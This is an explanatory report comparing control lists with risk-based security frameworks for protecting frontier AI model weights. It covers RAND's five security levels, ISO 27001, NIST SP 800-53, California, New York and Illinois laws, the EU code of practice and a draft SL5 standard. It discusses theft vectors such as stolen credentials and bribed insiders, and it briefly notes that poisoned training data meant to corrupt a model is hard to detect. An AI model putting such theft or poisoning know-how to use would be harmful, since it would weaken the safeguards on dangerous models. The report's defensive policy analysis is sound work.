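# Control Lists and Risk-Based Frameworks for Securing Frontier AI Developers: What the Evidence on Security Standards Shows

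## Control lists, risk-based frameworks and the risk that remains

An information security standard sets out how an organisation should protect its data and computer systems. Some standards, called control lists, name the safeguards, or controls, that every organisation must have, such as a firewall or a second person's approval before anyone opens a sensitive file. Others, called risk-based frameworks, require each organisation to work out what could go wrong and choose controls to match. Governments and large customers often insist on one or the other, and auditors can certify organisations against several of these standards. A certified organisation still runs some risk, which security specialists call residual risk.

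Most of what researchers know about residual risk comes from ordinary companies and public bodies. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, are new to the subject. If a government made a control list mandatory for them, would the research on standards predict how well the list would protect them, especially against model theft?

### Model weights

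An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model does its job well. The weights are then stored in files, which run to terabytes for a frontier model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect these files. The study cites training cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who copies the weights can therefore use the model without paying to train it. The only other thing they need is the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, and they may be able to work that out from the weights.

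The thief also escapes the restrictions and monitoring that the developer places on its customers. If the model can help with a cyberattack or with dangerous biology, much of the harm falls on people who have no connection with the company. The company cannot undo the loss. RAND knows of one leak, or two under a looser definition, that permanently put a model near the frontier at the time beyond its developer's control. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

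A rule about weights at least has a definite object to protect, which a developer can keep in a few places and watch closely. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with a developer's research ideas, which spread through code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### Three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. A technology-based rule applies when the firm acts, and it specifies what equipment to use or what steps to follow. A performance-based rule applies to results, and it lets the firm choose its methods as long as it achieves or avoids a stated outcome. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage, and it requires the firm to study its own hazards and write internal rules for dealing with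 them.

Their main example of a management-based rule comes from food safety. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at every stage of production, pick out the points where they could control those hazards, set a limit for each point, and plan what to do when a reading went over the limit. The department's guides offered examples, but the processors chose the limits and the technology themselves. They did not need advance approval for their plans, though an inspector could later find a plan inadequate.

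Rules for protecting model weights can be of all three kinds. "Keep the weights only on servers, and require two people to approve access" prescribes means, and a standard made up of such rules is a control list. "No criminal group may be able to copy the weights" is an outcome-based rule. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, also describe outcomes, since each is defined by the strongest attacker a system should stop. "Assess the threats to the weights, choose controls and review them every year" prescribes a management process, so it belongs with the risk-based frameworks. If a criminal group copies the weights, the developer has broken the outcome-based rule but may have fully complied with either of the other two.

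### Where the main standards fall

The clearest control lists come from outside the AI industry. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, binds businesses that handle card data, mostly through their contracts with banks and card companies. It groups its requirements under twelve headings, and many are very specific. One, for example, is to install critical security updates within a month. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, is much shorter. It covers firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access and malware protection. A company earns the basic certificate by answering a questionnaire that an assessor reviews. A higher grade, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on technical tests.

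NIST SP 800-171, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. The second revision had 110 requirements, and the third, published in 2024, has 97. RAND already includes SP 800-171, or an equivalent, among the measures for its third level of AI security.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose version 2.0 also dates from 2024, takes the other approach. It groups security work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under each function, it lists desired outcomes in general terms, such as the proper management of users' credentials, but does not specify how strong the protection must be. An organisation describes its current state and the state it wants, then works on the difference. NIST does not issue certificates for following the framework.

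RAND notes that general frameworks have moved away from preset security levels and towards letting each organisation define its own requirements. This makes the frameworks easier to fit to a particular business, but two organisations facing the same attacker can reach very different conclusions about how much security is enough. RAND considers this reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, where an organisation is responsible mainly for its own economic well-being, but a problem where its security matters to society at large. The second case plainly includes a frontier developer whose model could do serious harm in the wrong hands.

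### One cycle of ISO 27001

ISO 27001 is the best-known risk-based framework that leads to a certificate. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish it jointly, and the current edition is *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). Organisations certified under the previous edition had until 31 October 2025 to move to it, according to *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

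A developer seeking its first certificate begins by choosing which part of its business the certificate will cover. The standard requires it to consider how that part depends on everything outside it, but a certificate for its customer service systems would still be no evidence about the security of the computers that hold the model weights.

Next the developer decides what level of risk it will accept. It then identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, and gives each one an owner with the authority to deal with it. One risk might be that a researcher with legitimate access copies the weights to a private drive. The developer estimates the consequences, which are severe, and the realistic likelihood, which it may judge to be low. It combines the two into a level of risk, compares that level with the criteria it set earlier, and ranks the risk against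 the others.

The next step is to treat the risk. The developer might let researchers work with the model only through software that cannot output the files. It can design such a control itself or borrow one from any source. It must then compare its controls with Annex A, a reference list at the back of the standard, to verify that it has left out nothing necessary. ISMS.online's *What is Annex A, and what has changed?*, a guide from a compliance software company, reports that the list has 93 controls, down from 114 in the earlier edition.

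The developer uses the comparison to write a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, the justification for them, whether each is in operation yet, and the reason for excluding any Annex A control. The risk owners then approve a risk treatment plan and accept the residual risk. The developer keeps records of all this, and monitoring, internal audits and management reviews start the cycle again.

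An organisation can leave out any control in Annex A if it gives a reason, but it cannot leave out any of the clauses that describe the process. ISO/IEC also states that outside parties can use the standard to judge an organisation's ability to meet its "own information security requirements". Those requirements depend on the organisation's own assessment of risk. If the developer in the example underestimates how likely a researcher is to steal, or sets a generous criterion for accepting risk, it can follow every step correctly and still end up with weak protection.

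### One cycle of SP 800-53

American federal agencies follow a different cycle, set out in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). It has seven steps: prepare, categorise the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system, and monitor it. Agencies select the controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue, which groups them into 20 families.

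The agency categorises a system by how much harm would follow if it lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. It rates the harm from each loss as low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the rating of the whole system. A server that held model weights might be rated high for confidentiality and only low for availability, since a day's outage would do little harm, but it would still count as a high-impact system.

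The rating determines which of three baselines applies. A baseline is a preset selection of controls from the catalogue, and NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* supplies one for each level of impact. The agency then tailors the baseline to the threats it faces, the technology it uses and the work it does, which can mean removing controls, adding them or making them more specific. Where many organisations run the same kind of system, someone may publish an overlay, a ready-made set of such changes, so that each organisation does not have to work them out alone.

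After the agency has put the controls in place and assessors have examined them, a senior manager called the authorising official decides whether the system may run. NIST (2021) sets out the rules for this decision in a guide to the authorisation step. Only the official can accept the risk, and the official cannot delegate the decision. The official also cannot be the system's owner, because that would create a conflict of interest. The documents the official receives include the assessors' findings and a plan for correcting known deficiencies. A system may not start without authorisation, but it can start with some weaknesses uncorrected if the official has seen them and judged them tolerable. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the chief information officer is the authorising official.

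The two cycles differ in whose losses count. The authorising official must weigh risks to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency. Under ISO 27001, the organisation must identify interested parties and their requirements, but it can choose which of those requirements its security system will address, except where laws or contracts may dictate the choice.

### A difference of degree

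When the two cycles are compared, control lists and risk-based frameworks seem to differ less than their names suggest. ISO 27001 includes a list, Annex A, which the certification body DQS describes as a set of possible controls that organisations can supplement from elsewhere. Still, a company that uses none of the 93 controls has to justify leaving out each one. The SP 800-53 baselines are also lists, but an agency chooses which one to start from by judging impact. For SP 800-171, NIST tailored the moderate baseline once on behalf of all contractors and made the result a list. PCI DSS, by contrast, has become more flexible, and since version 4.0 has allowed a business to meet the purpose of many requirements using its own methods.

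The standards' controls overlap heavily. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, a table that matches SP 800-53 controls to those in ISO 27001's Annex A, pairs the SP 800-53 control on managing user accounts with four Annex A controls, and the one on giving users no more access than they need with five. The standards differ mostly in who may drop a control, and on what grounds. Under Cyber Essentials, nobody in the company can. Under SP 800-53, the agency can, but an official who does not own the system must accept the resulting risk. Under ISO 27001, the company can if it gives a written reason and the risk owner consents.

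MacDougall (2023), in *Avoiding a Compliance-First Mindset and Choosing a Risk-First Attitude*, argues that many compliance standards fall behind new threats and do not rank their controls by risk, and that audits tend to consist of yes-or-no questions about a single moment. She names Target and Equifax as companies that may have been compliant but were still vulnerable to attack. She writes as a practitioner and gives no figures, and only part of her argument is specific to control lists. A standard that does not rank its controls may well lead a company to spend as much on a trivial control as on a vital one. But an auditor can tick boxes just as easily on a Statement of Applicability, and risk assessments also go out of date. RAND argues that too much flexibility can leave an organisation insecure even when it follows the instructions, while too much prescription can draw attention away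 from what the organisation needs.

### Residual risk and its four sources

NIST's online glossary gives three definitions of *residual risk* from different publications. Two are nearly the same and define it as the portion of risk that remains after an organisation has applied its security measures. The third defines it as the risk that remains after risk responses, which is broader because an organisation can respond to a risk by accepting, avoiding, mitigating, sharing or transferring it (NIST, 2024). The narrower sense is the useful one for model weights, because a developer that buys insurance transfers part of its own financial loss but leaves the weights just as easy to steal.

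The narrower sense can be put as a formula. An attack vector is a distinct way of reaching a target, such as a stolen password or a bribed employee. For each vector *v*, let *n*(*v*) be the number of attempts in a year and *s*(*v*) the chance that one attempt succeeds against the controls as they really are. If a successful theft costs *L*, then

residual risk = *L* × the sum, over all vectors, of *n*(*v*) × *s*(*v*).

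In an invented example, a developer faces 100 theft attempts a year: 50 with stolen passwords, 30 through unpatched software and 20 through bribed employees. Without controls, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, so the developer should expect one theft a year. It is then certified against a control list that requires strong login checks and prompt software updates. If those two controls were actually in place, worked perfectly and covered every route, the expected number of thefts would be zero. It remains above zero for four reasons.

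**Controls that exist only on paper.** The developer has an update policy, but nobody follows it, so the 30 attempts through unpatched software succeed as often as before and contribute 0.3 thefts a year. The documents in both cycles allow for this. A Statement of Applicability may list a control as necessary but not yet in operation, and the file that goes to an authorising official describes the system as it was around the time of its assessment, possibly some months earlier. These gaps can arise without dishonesty. A false answer on a questionnaire has the same effect, but nothing in the file reveals it.

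**A control can be in place but weak.** If the login checks exist but a competent attacker gets past them half the time, the 50 password attempts now have a 0.5% chance each and add 0.25 expected successes. An assessor who asks only whether the control exists will miss this. In its advice on ordinary good practice, RAND addresses the problem by recommending that a company make sure it enforces its password rules and login checks correctly and everywhere.

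**Coverage gaps.** Nothing on the developer's list deals with bribery, so those 20 attempts add 0.2 even under perfect compliance. Serious standards have similar gaps. NIST says that its baselines do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers, often working for states, who stay inside a network for a long time), and that an organisation facing either will probably need further controls from the catalogue. Tailoring is supposed to add those controls, but only works if the people doing it notice the gap. This gap matters for frontier developers because the experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk to model weights. RAND also warns that investment against one category of attack does not compensate for a gap in another. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive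 co-wrote the RAND study, puts the number of distinct attack vectors at 38. Under a risk-based framework, a company can also create a gap itself when its assessment misses a vector or a risk owner decides to accept one.

**Attackers who adapt.** The example so far assumes that attackers behave as they did before the certificate. Suppose instead that half of those who used stolen passwords switch to bribery because of the login checks. Twenty-five attempts then move from a 0.5% chance of success to a 1% chance, which adds another 0.125 expected successes. Attackers can also invent routes that no list contains. RAND assumes that such vectors already exist, unknown to security experts, and notes that most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years. Standards bodies revise their lists in response, but attackers can change methods without the public review that NIST requires for every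 proposed change to its baselines, partly to keep them stable.

The total is 0.875 expected thefts a year, compared with one if there were no controls. For model weights, the chance of at least one theft matters more than the expected number, because a single stolen copy is enough to do most of the damage. If the attempts are independent, the controls reduce that chance from about 63% to about 58%. Perfect compliance with the same list would have reduced it to about 18% if attackers never changed their methods.

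The numbers are made up, but real ones would combine in the same way. A better audit can find a paper control, and a realistic test can find a weak one. Neither will find a coverage gap, because the organisation is doing everything the standard requires, and an adaptive attacker can switch to a method the standard doesn't cover. If all 80 of the other attempts had moved to bribery, the developer would still have expected one theft a year, the same as before it had any controls, even with flawless login checks and updates. How many attackers would switch depends on how much they want this particular company's files rather than another's.

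## What laws and draft standards ask of frontier AI developers

As of December 2026, California is the only American state with a law in force on how frontier developers protect their model weights. The law requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own security practices, but it doesn't name any specific controls. New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly the same wording, which take effect later. The European Union has a code that comes closer to a control list, but developers can decline to sign it. The most detailed list is a draft by a non-profit group, which doubts whether a private company could carry out all of it alone.

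### One clause in three state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law's text, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires these developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they approach ten subjects, including tests for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and responses to serious incidents. The framework must also describe the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

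SB 53 makes developers comply with their own frameworks, so a developer whose framework says that two people must approve all access to the weights must apply that rule. If the framework says only that the developer restricts access appropriately, it promises so little that the developer can hardly break it. Either version seems to satisfy the clause. The developer can also drop the two-person rule later, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It can black out passages to protect its security, which is sensible, but outsiders may then be unable to tell a strict framework from a vague one.

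SB 53 is what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. It requires less on security than ISO 27001 does because it has no equivalent of Annex A, ISO 27001's list of reference controls. A developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but it can choose which ones.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its main article in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's clause on weights, except that developers must describe their practices "in detail". It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules under the act. The office could probably require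 fuller descriptions of how developers protect weights, since the act expressly allows further reporting and publication requirements. The act does not mention requiring particular controls.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which contains the same clause on weights. The duty to publish and follow a framework begins on 1 January 2028. In both New York and Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

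A developer that takes security seriously may well write a demanding framework anyway, which the law then lets the state enforce. But the law also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, because the attorney general can later accuse it of breaking any specific commitment, while a general one carries much less legal risk.

### What the Illinois audit can find

Illinois went further than the other two states by becoming the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents and whatever else the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's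 premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the act's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

Such an audit is mainly useful for finding controls that exist only on paper. If the framework requires two-person approval and engineers routinely skip it, a competent auditor has a good chance of finding out. But a developer whose framework doesn't address bribery may still have complied in full, and the auditor doesn't have to report the gap.

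The outcome is less certain for a control that exists but is weak. An auditor could hire someone to try to forge an approval, but the act does not require this. It refers only to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. It also requires the auditor to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, who do not necessarily know how to break into a server. It does not require experience working with experts in information security.

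### A European list that allows substitutes

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for them, but what counts as adequate is open to argument. To help developers comply, the European Commission released a code of practice on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The experts who chaired the drafting describe the code as voluntary. A developer can sign it as a way of complying with the Act or try to show compliance another way.

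The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* combines all three kinds of rule. A signatory first sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. The goal is an outcome-based rule, although the signatory writes much of it. Appendix 4 then lists 25 objectives, each with specific measures. Finally, a management-based rule requires the signatory to report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, on how its measures meet the goal.

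Some of the measures are as specific as those in PCI DSS. The signatory keeps a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. It encrypts the weights in transit and, as appropriate, in storage, with at least 256-bit security, and keeps the keys in a dedicated chip. It decrypts the weights only for legitimate use, in memory that does not retain them. At least every six months, it reviews which people and programs have access. Other measures apply to staff, such as background checks, training on insider threats and periodic tests of employees' integrity. A developer that followed the code would have at least some defence against the bribed employee whom the hypothetical control list in the previous section failed to stop.

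A signatory may replace most of these measures if its alternative achieves the same objective, but it must justify the replacement in its report. The code is therefore about as flexible as PCI DSS and stricter than ISO 27001. For example, a developer that dropped background checks would still need another way to keep hostile recruits away from the weights.

Appendix 4 is a baseline, as the glossary defines the term. How much it requires in practice will depend on how closely the AI Office examines the justifications. Several measures, including external security reviews and authorized attempts to break in, apply only "as appropriate". The security commitment also does not apply to any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. This exemption is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from such a model.

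### Two federal routes

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law on American defence policy, directs the Department of Defense to draw up a framework of cyber and physical security practices for the AI systems it uses, building on existing references such as NIST's publications. The framework must cover subjects including insider threats, supply chains and theft, and the department chooses the controls. The framework could become a control list for some developers, but it would bind them only as defence contractors.

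The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte with a text dated 22 July, could apply to developers whether or not they sell to the government. Section 4(a)(2)(G) covers the security of weights in wording similar to that of the state laws. Unlike those laws, the bill would also give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks (section 3(b)). The requirements would have to address every subject a framework covers, including the security of weights, and the Under Secretary would review them at least once a year.

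It is unclear whether this would produce a control list. Under the bill's wording, the Under Secretary could require every framework to commit the developer to specific controls, such as two-person approval and isolated servers, which would amount to a control list. The Under Secretary could also require only that every framework describe the developer's rules on access, in which case developers would have more to document but as much freedom as before. As in Illinois, an independent auditor would check each year whether the developer had complied with its own framework.

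The bill adds further oversight for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Government-licensed verification organisations would judge whether these companies achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This part comes closer to an outcome-based rule. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a strange test for the protection of weights, because if two models would be equally dangerous in a thief's hands, the one with far greater benefits could pass with weaker protection.

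The bill is stronger than the state laws on reporting the theft of weights, because its definition of a reportable incident includes any unauthorised access to them. All three states make developers report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency copied the weights and used them quietly, the developer might have nothing to report. Reporting matters for enforcement and for learning which frameworks work. If developers do not have to report thefts, a government cannot compare the records of companies with strict frameworks and companies with vague ones.

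### RAND's five levels

None of the state laws specifies how strong an attacker a developer should be able to stop. The European code leaves much of that choice to the signatory, but it mentions RAND's 2024 study of model weights as guidance that developers can use to explain their defences. That study includes a scale of attacker strength.

RAND's researchers divided attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. They estimated which classes could use each of the 38 attack vectors they had collected. Each security level corresponds to one class.

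| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
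| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Every signatory of the European code must include non-state outsiders and insiders among the attackers in its Security Goal. These attackers match SL3 fairly well. A signatory that also expected attacks from state agencies would have to aim for a higher level.

RAND attached a benchmark to each level, a set of controls that should be enough to reach it. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, later described the levels in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* as thresholds that come with benchmarks for achieving them. A developer could install every control in the SL3 benchmark and still fall short of SL3 because one control worked badly or a criminal group found a route that RAND had missed. A developer could also reach SL3 without all of those controls if it stopped such groups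 by means that RAND had not thought of.

A law could require developers to reach SL3, but compliance would be hard to test directly. An inspector cannot wait for a criminal syndicate to attack, and hiring ten professionals for several months to simulate such an attack would be slow and expensive. Most inspections would probably check the benchmark instead, so the outcome-based rule would in practice work as a control list.

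### A draft list for the strongest attackers

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun drafting controls for SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of a decision to do so. Contributors to the draft include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

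Version 0.1 is an overlay on SP 800-53. For each control, it reproduces NIST's wording, fills in some of the values that NIST leaves to the organisation, and adds guidance. For example, NIST's control on dual authorisation requires two people to approve certain actions and lets the organisation decide which ones. The overlay highlights operations on the protected models and their encryption keys, and requires at least one of the two people to hold the highest level of internal clearance. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The planned complete list would build on the controls that the US defence department already uses for classified cloud systems.

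The assumed attacker is the strongest that RAND describes, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. Few companies in any industry plan for such an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose model could speed up the creation of better ones. They think a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage such a model.

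The developer builds a network with no connection to any outside network. Smaller zones within it, called weight enclaves, hold the weights and the systems that must work on them directly. Each enclave stays within a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Only tested and digitally signed software runs in the enclaves, so researchers cannot try out new code there and instead run experiments in confined environments in the wider network.

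A **bandwidth limit** uses hardware at the edge of each enclave to cap the rate at which data can leave. The weights are far larger than most of the model's answers, so a suitable cap lets the answers out but makes copying the weights impractically slow, even if nobody notices the theft. In the residual risk formula, the cap lowers the chance of success, *s*(*v*), for every attack vector that ends with the weights leaving over the network, while most controls lower it for only one vector or a few. Few other controls do as much about coverage gaps, because the cap also works against vectors that nobody has discovered.

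The cap does not stop a person from carrying a storage device out of the building, and it fails if the weights are not much larger than the data that must legitimately leave. The draft gives no figure for the cap and leaves the right threshold as an open question. Developers set their own caps so that theft would be infeasible "within acceptable time scales", so a developer with a lenient standard for what is acceptable could comply and gain little protection.

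**Staff and buildings.** Every position in the company gets one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and at the top two levels the company also interviews them and their referees. From the third level up, staff report their foreign contacts. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The rooms that house the network follow an adapted version of US rules for storing intelligence secrets, with shielded walls and no wireless devices. Only people at the highest level may enter without an escort, and two of them must always be present.

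The draft requires AI chips that can block the computer that hosts them from reading their memory, in case an attacker has taken control of that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of this protection. New features have to be designed into a chip years before it goes on sale, and according to the draft, suitable chips may not arrive in time. If a government made the draft compulsory today, developers might be unable to buy the chips it requires.

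Thiergart and colleagues highlight three other uncertainties. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a determined state's agents. They do not know whether anyone can reliably detect training data or other input designed to corrupt a model, and they describe the best current defences as insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They also doubt that long-distance links can withstand such adversaries, even with two encryption devices from different makers in series. If the links are not safe, developers will have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on physical media, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

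The authors also leave smaller questions open. The company's own security chief certifies that its buildings meet the standard, and it is unclear how much that certificate means compared with a government's. It is also unclear whether privacy law in California and Illinois would permit all the staff monitoring the authors have in mind. Those are two of the three states that require developers to describe how they guard against insiders, and they may also restrict one way of doing it.

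Even this draft is not a pure control list, because the developer decides which of its models are capable enough to need SL5 protection, which sensitive actions need two people, and which methods it will use against tampering. A company that wanted to avoid the requirements could decide that its latest model fell below the threshold.

### NIST's overlays

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53 to AI. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for five situations. Four concern organisations that use AI, for example as an assistant or as a group of agents, and the fifth concerns AI developers. NIST started with how people build and use AI, whereas the SL5 Task Force started with an attacker to defend against. An overlay for all developers has to suit firms that foreign agencies have little reason to attack, so it is unlikely to require windowless rooms and shielded racks. The overlays are voluntary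 for private companies unless a law or contract makes them binding, which the defence department's framework or the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could do.

### Who should write the rules

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that federal agencies should be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the result, which could include minimum safety measures drawn from the industry's own commitments. Its reasons include that the public needs some recourse against a company that fails to protect it, and that SB 53 has no good way of keeping up to date. The text of SB 53 supports the second point. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, and nobody is assigned to recommend better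 security.

ARI presented New York's RAISE Act as the better model because the bill the legislature passed required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. Four months later, the amendment replaced that text, and the act now requires companies to describe their practices, as in California. The earlier text was not a control list either, since a duty to take reasonable precautions lets a company choose its own controls. But a court can find that choice inadequate, which it cannot easily do when the company's duty is to describe its practices.

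Lawmakers have given some reasons for their lighter approach. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that it wanted more transparency about the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Under the European code, if a developer finds a cheaper way to reach the same level of security, that counts as progress that others might adopt. Some companies object even to a voluntary code. Meta declined to sign the European one in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the AI Act.

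The cost argument has some force against the measures at the top of RAND's scale. A compulsory bandwidth limit, for instance, might stop a developer from training a model in several places at once, while a competitor in a country without the rule would not face that limit. The argument is much weaker against requiring a register of where the weights are stored. A law could require every frontier developer to adopt the inexpensive measures and leave the extreme ones for later.

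The European code's chairs are more concerned with keeping the rules up to date than with whether they are compulsory. They asked the Commission to review the safety and security chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit; a list that allows substitute controls needs people who can judge whether the substitutes are good enough.

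Nevo and the SL5 Task Force both prioritise preparing for SL5. Nevo proposes a national programme of work on hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the American government and industry could protect AI systems at SL5 if doing so became strategically important. The Task Force also wants developers to have the option of SL5, and leaves the decision to them. If construction and chip design take years, a mandate issued in an emergency would come too late for a company that had not prepared. But preparing is expensive, and a developer that expects no mandate has less reason to pay for it.

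Thiergart and colleagues also see a supporting role for government. Companies can vet employees using only sources that private organisations can lawfully use, so a state that ordered developers to keep out foreign intelligence services might have to help with the vetting.

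## Theory: when fixed rules work and when risk management works

California's lawmakers let each developer choose its own controls, while the SL5 Task Force wrote most of a control list itself. Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution faced the same choice long ago. Coglianese and Lazer classify the kinds of rules and offer a theory of when each works best.

### Alike firms and measurable results

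In the theory, a regulator wants to reach a goal, such as fewer cases of food poisoning, at the lowest total cost, including what firms spend on compliance and what the government spends on choosing, monitoring and enforcing the rule. Coglianese and Lazer point out that if the government's work cost nothing, any kind of rule would do. A government that knew everything could write an endlessly detailed list of required equipment and revise it whenever technology changed. Real governments usually know less than firms do about how to make production safer, and firms have little reason to share what they know or to spend money on benefits that go to other people.

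Which rule is cheapest depends on how easily the regulator can measure the result it cares about, and on how similar firms are to one another and how much they change from year to year. If inspectors can measure a chimney's emissions, the regulator can set a limit and let the factory decide how to meet it. If most firms use similar equipment that changes slowly, the regulator can work out a good method once and prescribe it to all of them.

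| | Firms alike and stable | Firms varied or changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Prescribe outcomes or means | Prescribe outcomes |
| **Results costly to measure** | Prescribe means | Prescribe management |

The case for management-based rules is strongest in the bottom right-hand corner, mainly because the alternatives do badly there. Coglianese and Lazer say the benefits are only potential, since a firm told to plan for the public good may plan for its own good instead. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash think such strategies can produce positive results, but not large or reliable enough for the strategies to become society's main approach to protecting the environment.

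### Few developers and hidden thefts

The goal of securing model weights is to prevent theft, but success is very hard to measure because copying a file leaves the original in place. A developer with no known thefts may have excellent security, may have been lucky, or may have had its weights stolen without noticing.

Even perfect detection would not help much, because there are so few developers. Suppose that each of five companies has a 10% chance of a theft every year and would certainly notice one. There is still a 21% chance that three years pass without a theft, so a regulator would be wrong to treat three years without one as proof of good security.

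Coglianese and Lazer allow for substitutes for direct measurement. For example, a regulator can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. The nearest equivalent for model weights is a simulated attack by hired experts. This measures how well a company performs against those experts, but the regulator needs to know how well that predicts its performance against a foreign intelligence agency, which is much less certain than the link between fuel and emissions.

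Frontier developers only partly meet the theory's conditions for fixed rules. They all keep their weights on specialised computers and give some staff and software access to them, so at any one time they have more in common than the meat processors and chemical plants that Coglianese and Lazer studied. There are also few enough developers for a regulator to get to know each one, which makes it easier to write a good list. But fixed rules also require stability over time, and developers replace their chips, software and working methods so quickly that a list that fits all of them this year may no longer fit any of them in three years.

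That seems to put the industry along the bottom row of the table, between prescribing means and prescribing management. But a regulator can mix approaches. Coglianese and Lazer note that the same test can apply to each part of a problem, and that the US Department of Agriculture combined its planning rules for meat processors with limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. Encrypting weights and keeping a register of copies are much the same everywhere and change slowly, so a list suits them. The way researchers work with a new model differs between companies and changes often, which favours a planning duty. An inspector can directly measure whether data leaves a building faster than a cap allows.

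### Why a firm might prefer not to look

Coglianese and Lazer also ask whether the law should require firms to plan, to carry out their plans, or both. Planning costs the firm *C*. Carrying out the plan brings it a payoff *M*, which may be negative. The firm learns *M* only after planning, and before then has only an expectation, E(*M*).

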